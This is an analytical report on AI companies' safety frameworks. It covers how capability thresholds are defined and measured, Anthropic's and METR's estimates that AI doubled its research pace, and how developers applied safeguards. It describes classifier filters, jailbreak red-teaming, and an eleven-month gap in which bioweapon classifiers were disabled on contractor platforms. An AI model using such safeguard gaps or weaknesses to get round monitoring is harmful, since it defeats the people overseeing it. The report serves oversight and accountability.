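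None of these figures limits risk, because none comes with a probability. If a model adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is one death in a thousand years. If another model adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of the same attack, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. Both models could cause the same harm, but most people would accept only the first. Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none that described how it had decided how much risk to tolerate.

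Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and leaves numerical definitions to the separate documents it writes to comply with laws such as California's.

### Counting computer operations

Compute thresholds contain no vague adjectives. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a general-purpose model must treat it as posing systemic risk, and take on extra duties, unless it can show otherwise. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the limit. Training it on 5 percent more text would put it over the limit but make it hardly any more dangerous.

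Developers can work out this figure before training starts, and a poor test result can't lower it. That makes it useful for choosing which models to examine, but it is a poor guide to danger, partly because training methods keep improving. Anthropic's policy includes a worked example in which they become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the abilities that once took 10<sup>25</sup> operations with about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the legal line. The line would have become more lenient without anyone amending it, because a model just below it could be as capable as one that once took about nine times as many operations.

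Companies can also improve a model without repeating the most compute-intensive part of its training. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". A count of training operations captures little of this improvement, and none of the capability users add later with better prompts and tools.

OpenAI has since proposed a number that measures the result of training. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary from December, reports that the company wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at a series of agreed thresholds. OpenAI has left the thresholds open, but it suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives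 each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. This measure would reflect more efficient training, which would reduce the problem with operation counts. But a model's average skill at predicting text doesn't show whether it can plan a cyberattack, and the result depends on which text the testers choose.

### How the frameworks scored

The broadest attempt to grade the companies' frameworks is the December 2025 review by Stelling and colleagues. Most of its findings concern what the frameworks leave unstated. The review scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the scoring and two more checked it for consistency. A company got 0 percent on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject and 100 percent if it met the highest standard. Firm promises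 scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

| Company | Overall score | Score for setting and measuring risk limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best practice from any company on each criterion | 54% | 39% |

In the last row, a framework that copied the best available answer on every point would score 54 percent overall but only 39 percent on risk limits, the lowest of the four areas in the review. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they had much less to copy on thresholds. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or below on quantified thresholds for risk. The example that Stelling and colleagues singled out for praise was OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.

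Companies found it much easier to quantify their own schedules. Anthropic got full marks for specifying how often it would test its models, both in months and in growth in computing power, and Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Anthropic's current policy also requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. These are among the firmest commitments in the policy because anyone can tell whether a report is late, though a report published on time may still contain a lenient judgment.

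The companies' discretion was most obvious in how they would respond when a threshold was crossed. Only four companies scored at least 50 percent for their pause commitments. One of them was xAI, which had promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Google DeepMind still only listed safeguards that its response "may include".

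Several companies had also put off deciding what their most demanding safeguards would be. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, described deployment safeguards for three of its four capability levels, but not for the fourth. Anthropic's framework at the time had the same gap at its higher level. OpenAI hadn't specified safeguards for Critical capabilities either, but it promised to "halt further development" until it had. That promise makes the gap much less dangerous, because OpenAI would have to stop development for as long as the safeguards were missing. It also gives OpenAI a strong reason to write a standard that its model can already meet.

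These scores deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, so a company could score well by setting a clear threshold that was far too high. Companies outside the five leading developers got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have better ideas, or they may find it easier to make promises that their weaker models are unlikely to trigger. The reviewers' organization, SaferAI, had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Finally, the scoring required judgment, and the reviewers admit that the boundary between a 25 and a 50 isn't always sharp.

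Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but two other graders rank Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta in its AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators. Both graders cover practices outside the frameworks, such as safety research. Meta had written more explicit commitments about modeling risks and monitoring released models, but Google DeepMind apparently did more that it hadn't promised.

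### Why developers leave the tests open

Developers reply that they know too little to be more exact. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be needed. In 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance, saying that they might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It has also found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models, and now prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is low.

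Anthropic concedes the main drawback, that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation. That would make a verbal threshold firmer because the company would no longer interpret it, but until such bodies exist, Anthropic interprets its own thresholds.

The argument about tests is convincing, because a developer that committed in 2023 to a particular biology exam might now be relying on one that every leading model passes. Even where Anthropic has used numbers, as in its threshold for automated research, it reports that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

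Uncertainty about future tests is a weaker reason for leaving "significantly" undefined, because a company can decide how much extra help would worry it without knowing which test it will use in 2028. Anthropic could define a significant increase as tripling a novice's chance of success, or raising it by ten percentage points, and leave its scientists to find the best way to estimate the effect. They would still disagree about the estimate, but that would be a disagreement about a fact, and executives could no longer wait for the result before deciding what the word meant.

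## How is it decided whether a threshold has been crossed?

Developers usually test a model for abilities that it would need to be dangerous, and if it lacks one, they conclude that it is below the threshold. This works well while models fail the tests. Once models start to pass, developers have to rely more on estimates and on the opinions of their own staff. Anthropic had to do this in 2026 with its threshold for automated AI research. It found in February and again in August that its models were below the threshold, then declared in November that the threshold had been met.

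### When a model passes the tests

If a model fails a test, the developer may be able to rule out that it has crossed the threshold, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it has, because a model may know the steps for growing a virus and still be poor at coaching someone through them. Researchers call a test saturated when models score close to full marks, because it can't distinguish a model that has only just mastered it from one far more capable. The developer can then write a harder test, ask people who know the model well for their judgment, or apply the safeguards without establishing whether the model needs them.

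Anthropic did the last of these with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its February 2026 Risk Report summarises a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with internet access but no Claude model scored 25 percent. Those given Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set the threshold for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards at 2.8 times, so the model was below it. Every participant made critical errors.

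But the result had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. A true score of 50 percent would be twice the control group's, and one of 76 percent about three times. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the model over three days and found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic decided that it was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards". It did rule out the need for them for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model whose users scored 1.7 times as much as the control group.

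An executive who wanted to avoid the safeguards could have pointed out that 2.5 is less than 2.8, but Anthropic used its discretion to be stricter than its own threshold required. However, a finding that "we can't rule it out" describes the company's confidence rather than the model, so outsiders have little to check, and years may pass without anyone establishing how dangerous the model is.

### A survey of sixteen employees

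Automated research was harder to test. In February 2026 the threshold covered models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic therefore looked at whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was simpler to assess, reasoning that a model unable to do that job couldn't replace the whole staff.

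By the time Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, it had nearly run out of useful tests. In one internal set of tasks, models had to improve machine-learning code and train smaller models, and Opus 4.6 got full or nearly full marks on most of them. Another set used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Its designer had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not match an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The model solved only about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software engineering tasks, but writing software is just part of a researcher's job.

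We learn very little about a model from a score 0.013 above a line set by judgement. But because of that score, Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out that Opus 4.6 met the capability threshold, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether the company could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. They said that it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

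METR obtained the survey questions and some details of the follow-up. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, all 16 answers would have been recorded as "unlikely", though few people would call a 40 percent chance very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in their own figure.

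Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them to ask what they meant, and reported that they had either "been forecasting an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it warned that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.

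Checking only the worrying answers can bias a survey even when everyone is honest. Suppose that four of 16 people think the model qualifies, twelve think it doesn't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then say yes, three of them by mistake. If the company follows up with only those six, it corrects the three mistakes but reports three instead of four, because it never finds the person who thinks the model qualifies but said no by mistake. Following up with all 16 would have caught both kinds of mistake.

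One of the five people never answered the question directly, even after Anthropic's follow-up. Anthropic counted the reply as a no and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected to this in the original version of its review. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no direct answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

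METR also thought the wording might have led people towards the reassuring answer. The survey began by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The table with the most important question said that Anthropic wanted to understand capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor and was more worried about whether anyone could answer accurately, because its own trials of AI's effect on software developers had made it doubt people's judgement of how much AI helps them. Employees who had hardly used the model would find it especially hard to guess how good it could become with better tools.

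The reasoning also had a gap, because a model that can't fully automate research might still speed it up a great deal. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. Those systems wouldn't have replaced the researchers, but progress might be much faster.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

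So Anthropic was probably right about this model, but its method might not have caught a more capable one. The survey also shows that even experts who work in the same building can interpret a verbal threshold differently. By the company's own account, several of the five people surveyed had been thinking of a different threshold, even though "entry-level researcher at Anthropic" sounds specific and they knew some of those researchers personally.

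### What counts as double

The current version of the policy, effective since July, quantifies "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in its models' overall capabilities, and if AI is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. In a normal year in Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as using nine times as much computing power with the old methods. Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), which a company that doubled its rate of progress would achieve in one year. Someone who took "double" to mean twice the ninefold increase would expect 18-fold, which is only about 1.3 times the normal rate because 9<sup>1.3</sup>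 is roughly 18.

The company's researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two. If computing power still only triples each year, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach a combined 81-fold gain, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a simple model of how much faster the researchers would have to work.

 

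Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. If only the researchers speed up, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of their speed-up, so tripling it requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, and raises the estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

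The median estimate in the February survey was that Opus 4.6 doubled productivity. If that was right, the same arithmetic implies that methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be only about 20 percent faster. Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

The policy also sets two baselines for the doubling. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. This prevents the company from mistaking recovery from a slow period for a dramatic acceleration. It also makes the threshold harder to reach than a comparison with the average rate would.

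Under the last condition, it has to be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The cause matters because models that improve a company's research may lead to better models, which improve the research further. If a company progresses faster because it hired 500 people, it has to hire more to speed up again.

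In July Anthropic added that AI's contribution doesn't count if overall progress is steady or slowing. Suppose good ideas have become so scarce that progress would have fallen to half its old rate, but AI tools keep it steady. AI has then made progress twice as fast as it would have been, but the threshold isn't met. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration. The change probably didn't affect the finding Anthropic published the next month, because the company's progress was speeding up.

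### Just under two in August

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, judged that the company did so with "noticeably less conviction" than before because its best task-based tests were now saturated. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's own data showed its models' capabilities growing at an increasing rate, although the company said the rate hadn't doubled.

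In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

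In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. According to Brinsa, METR objected that the public wording made a very close call look clearer than it was. METR wasn't accusing Anthropic of reaching the wrong answer, since "plausible" is weaker than "likely".

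The result depended heavily on whether Anthropic had to show that the threshold had been crossed or that it had not. For biological weapons, Anthropic had applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the need for them. If it had treated automated research the same way, its own statement that a speed-up above two was plausible would have been enough to count the threshold as crossed in August. Under the policy, however, the threshold is met if "we determine" that progress has doubled, so uncertainty favours treating it as not crossed. A company can change the outcome by switching between these two approaches while keeping the number the same.

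A reasonable argument for requiring a positive finding here is that estimates of research speed are very uncertain. A threshold that applied whenever a doubling was plausible might apply for years before anything dramatic happened. But if Anthropic wanted an early warning, it had less reason to wait until it was sure.

### METR's estimate in November

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day as its review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project. METR's team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence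 that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa adds that most but not all of the team held this view.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that these scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. The table compares this with the other estimates, and its right-hand column shows what each would mean for a company that started from the ninefold yearly increase in Anthropic's example. The index doesn't measure computing power, so those figures only illustrate how much the estimates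 differ.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Yearly increase from a ninefold baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Anthropic's leading indicator in August, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | 76-fold |
| METR's overall judgement in November | About 2, and possibly 1.3 or 3 | 81-fold, and possibly 17-fold or 729-fold |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 65-fold (27-fold to 470-fold) |
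| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| The same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 | 22-fold |

The 95 percent interval is more than 40 times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and 2. If Anthropic's August indicator was about as uncertain, and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true figure was above 2 was a little under half. Anthropic thought its overall estimate was more likely too high, which would reduce that chance, but the data still don't justify treating 1.97 as safely below the threshold.

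Brinsa explains that even this interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for uncertainty about which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and METR said most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A company that wanted a particular answer could therefore choose its assumptions and defend them on statistical grounds.

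The estimate of 1.4 is the hardest to interpret. METR offered two explanations for why the speed-up looks so much smaller when the analysis includes other companies' models. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look bigger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. The first explanation would count against a crossing, while the second might mean the lower figure is misleading.

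METR's study and Anthropic's policy also measure a doubling against different baselines. METR used Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period. If that period was 20 percent faster than METR's baseline, Anthropic would have to progress at 2.4 times METR's baseline rate to meet the threshold. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could have made the later increase look larger. Cotra, reading METR's report alongside the policy, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. That conclusion would be less secure if Anthropic's fastest earlier period was much faster than METR's baseline.

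METR had more evidence about the cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, this would mean that without AI it would be 1.2 times the old rate. The policy requires only that AI's role be plausible and substantial, so even a figure much lower than 80 percent would be enough.

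Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on AI's share. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. The figure is close to the tenfold speed-up needed to double progress in Cotra's model, but her estimate is also very uncertain. People who misjudged a smaller effect could also misjudge a larger one.

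The timing of the acceleration also shows that such a measure is slow to detect change. In February, Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year or so. METR's later analysis found a faster rate from October 2025 onwards. Anthropic would have had only a few months of data from the faster period when it wrote the February report, too little to distinguish a lasting change from one unusually good model. A company that waits for a clear trend may learn that it crossed the threshold months earlier.

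### Three filings in two weeks

Anthropic announced the crossing in documents for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company doing that in the United States has to file a prospectus, called an S-1, that describes its business and risks. Anthropic filed the first version on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as presenting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as the company's core business plan.

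In an amendment filed on 2 November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI speeding up its research. Yang (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report from the Chinese technology site DoNews, adds that Anthropic hadn't found any current model to be over the threshold and was still assessing the data. The company also said that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and was considering a policy change to keep people in control.

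Eight days later, Anthropic filed a second amendment. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic now said it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks and is dated the day before the amendment, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

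Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic's research is heading. The difference comes from the words "observe or expect" in the policy. If Anthropic had written only "observe", it could have accepted all of METR's figures in November and still said it was below the threshold.

Letting a forecast trigger the threshold is clearly useful when measurements lag by months, but it also makes the finding harder to check. An outsider can recalculate a trend from test scores, but an expectation about unreleased models depends on what the company knows about them. A cautious company could use a forecast to declare a crossing early, and a less cautious one could report that it didn't expect a doubling yet.

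Anthropic's commercial incentives were also unusual. A company normally has reasons to deny that its model is dangerous, but investors may welcome news that its research is moving twice as fast. DoNews noted that the disclosures both supported Anthropic's claim to a technological lead and warned investors that safety constraints could slow its business. A company also has reason to disclose known risks in a prospectus. So Anthropic's willingness to declare this crossing doesn't show that it would be as willing to declare one for biological weapons, which would have no obvious appeal to investors.

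METR's reports may have added pressure, but they can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic had warned that a crossing was imminent three days before they came out. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

The measurement problem has persisted since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy's web page on 2 December, it still listed the July version as current, so the definition of a doubling was the same as when the company declared that it had met that definition.

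### What the number changed

The figure gave people something definite to disagree about. In February, some of Anthropic's employees answered a different question from the one the company thought it had asked, but in the autumn METR, Cotra and Anthropic all tried to estimate how much faster the company was progressing, and each could explain where the others' figures came from. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) could report to a general audience that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. A disagreement over the word "dramatically" would have been much harder to report as news.

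The numerical threshold also helped show that Anthropic's public account was somewhat generous. If the threshold had been "dramatic acceleration" with no figure, Anthropic could have written in August that its research was significantly but not dramatically faster, and nobody could have shown that this description was generous. Because Anthropic had to compare its estimate with a threshold of two, METR could show how close the estimate was, but only because it had read the private version of the report. Someone who read only the public version would have known that Anthropic put the speed-up below two, but not whether the estimate was 1.3 or 1.97.

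The outcome, however, depended on Anthropic's judgment as well as the number. Anthropic chose the index, the baseline, and how confident it had to be before calling the threshold met. It then relied on the word "expect" to declare the threshold crossed, although it said it had not yet observed the crossing. All of these choices were open to argument, and some of them could change the result by more than the difference between 1.4 and 2. The policy gives a figure only for the minimum length of the baseline period.

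People can at least find out later whether a forecast was wrong. If Anthropic keeps publishing comparable scores, outsiders will be able to see by the end of 2027 whether its progress doubled, though they may still disagree about how much of that was due to AI.

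## Did companies do what they had promised when a threshold was reached?

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a new model and could not rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon. All three added safeguards and released the models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the additions as stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring. The companies broadly did what they had promised, but they already had these safeguards ready, so it is still unknown whether they would have delayed a release to develop them.

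The most serious recorded failure to keep such a promise went unnoticed for eleven months. When Anthropic and OpenAI held back prominent models in 2026, capability thresholds played little part in their decisions.

### Claude Opus 4 gets its safeguards

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required two sets of protections for a model past the weapons threshold. The ASL-3 deployment standard was meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from the model, and the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop people from stealing its weights. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed these protections, so it applied both standards on 22 May 2025, the day it released the model.

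In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for four layers of deployment safeguards. The company would control who could use its models with reduced safeguards, screen conversations as they happened, analyse them more slowly afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Classifiers, separate AI models that can stop an answer while Claude is still writing it, would do the screening. The system Anthropic launched in May 2025 broadly followed this plan. It was meant to block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most customers would rarely run into it.

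Outsiders could test part of this, since anyone with an account could try to get past the filters. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the UK AI Security Institute has been much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. But the institute can only attack the filters Anthropic gives it access to.

The security measures are harder to check. The August 2026 Risk Report lists ten, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. ai.rud.is points out that the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The standard covers criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic excluded some of those insiders only eight days before the launch.

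Anthropic might have done all this without a threshold, since it was already researching classifiers and many of its staff worried about biological weapons. But the safeguards were expensive. An early version of the classifiers, which Anthropic described in early 2025, added nearly a quarter to the cost of running the model. Few customers would have asked for the safeguards, and some biologists would have preferred not to have them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later retrained that model's filter to block far fewer harmless questions and checked that the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful content.

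The threshold probably had its clearest effect on timing. An executive could otherwise have suggested launching Opus 4 in May and adding the filters in the autumn, when they would be cheaper and make fewer mistakes, but the threshold meant that this would break a published promise. The three developers' similar behaviour isn't enough to establish whether their safety frameworks changed what they did, since there was no comparable company without one.

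### OpenAI's "High" models and Google's early warnings

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as having reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, and did the same with GPT-5 in August. In the agent's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm and was acting as a precaution. It trained the agent to refuse risky requests, monitored conversations for biological content and could suspend the accounts of people who misused it.

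OpenAI's threshold required the model's help to be "meaningful", and the company could have argued for months that it was not, but it didn't try. This fits the prediction that companies admit crossing a threshold when their safeguards are ready. However, a company that expects to cross a threshold and means to keep its promise will also have its safeguards ready in time.

The cybersecurity threshold was more contentious. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as High for cybersecurity. It added monitoring and a scheme that gave verified security professionals wider access. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which the group read as also requiring safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that those safeguards were for models that could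 also work by themselves for long periods. Both sides accepted that the model had reached the threshold, but they disagreed about what OpenAI then had to do, and OpenAI got to interpret the text.

Google DeepMind adds an early-warning level that a model should reach before the threshold itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early-warning level for cybersecurity in the spring of 2025. Google said that a revised model might reach the threshold within months, so it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google released it with extra precautions while it continued to study the model.

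The main advantage of an early warning is that a company can easily admit to it, since doing so has few consequences for the company. This probably gave Google some time. An early warning also makes compliance hard to judge, because Google's framework only suggested safeguards and almost any response would have been consistent with it.

| Model | Finding | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
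| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Whether the public filters resist attack |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Early warning in cybersecurity | Very little, since Google mainly promised more work |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry | Whether the model refuses and the filters hold |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Early warning for weapons | Whether the public version refuses |
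| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity | Whether the response matched the framework, which was open to dispute |

### Eleven months with the filters off

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 filters in May 2025, it did not run them on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August Risk Report, according to which roughly 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges through April 2026 with models whose biological classifiers could not block anything. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

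The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The staff who normally review suspicious conversations therefore had nothing to review, and nobody could find the problem cases later without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic's 2024 plan allowed exceptions, for example for safety testers who might need a model with weaker safeguards. The company would first assess how trustworthy a partner was and what it wanted to do. In this case, outside vendors did the vetting. Anthropic concedes in its report that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping" even the less expert attackers the company worries about. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got hired, for instance to do red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

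To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

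The review is fairly reassuring, though sampling was thinnest among red-teamers. By Anthropic's account, a red-teaming job was a likely way in for an attacker, and red-teamers have a good excuse for asking dangerous questions. Staff read only 30 of the group's 378 flagged transcripts. If they found nothing wrong in those 30, that result would not be surprising even if as many as one in ten of the 378 were suspicious. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 to flag the right conversations.

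Another reason Anthropic gave for thinking the gap did little harm was that most of the conversations were short, and building a biological weapon probably takes weeks of sustained help. Mowshowitz is less sure, because someone who has already solved most of the problems may be stuck on only one, and a single conversation could be enough to solve it.

Anthropic was more worried that its other controls might have similar gaps, and wrote that there was now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The filters were still off in February 2026, when its first Risk Report rated the risk from known types of biological and chemical weapons as very low. Anthropic now rates the February risk as low rather than very low, because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

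An outside review might not have caught this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. A reviewer with similar access in February could have questioned Anthropic's reasoning about the systems it described, but could not have discovered a system it had left out. Finding the gap would have required listing all the routes to a model and testing each one.

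Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of these reports in April 2026. The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not used this power.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failure. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, was persuaded by this one, partly because it disclosed embarrassing mistakes that Anthropic could have kept to itself. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have had no such gaps, not looked for them, or found some and not disclosed them. This makes companies hard to compare, because one that reports its failures will seem less reliable than one that doesn't report them.

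The case also shows that a precise trigger would have helped little. If Anthropic had strictly applied its threshold of 2.8 times and Opus 4 had scored 3, the company would have switched on the same filters with the same gap in them.

### Missed dates, unfinished safeguards and late reports

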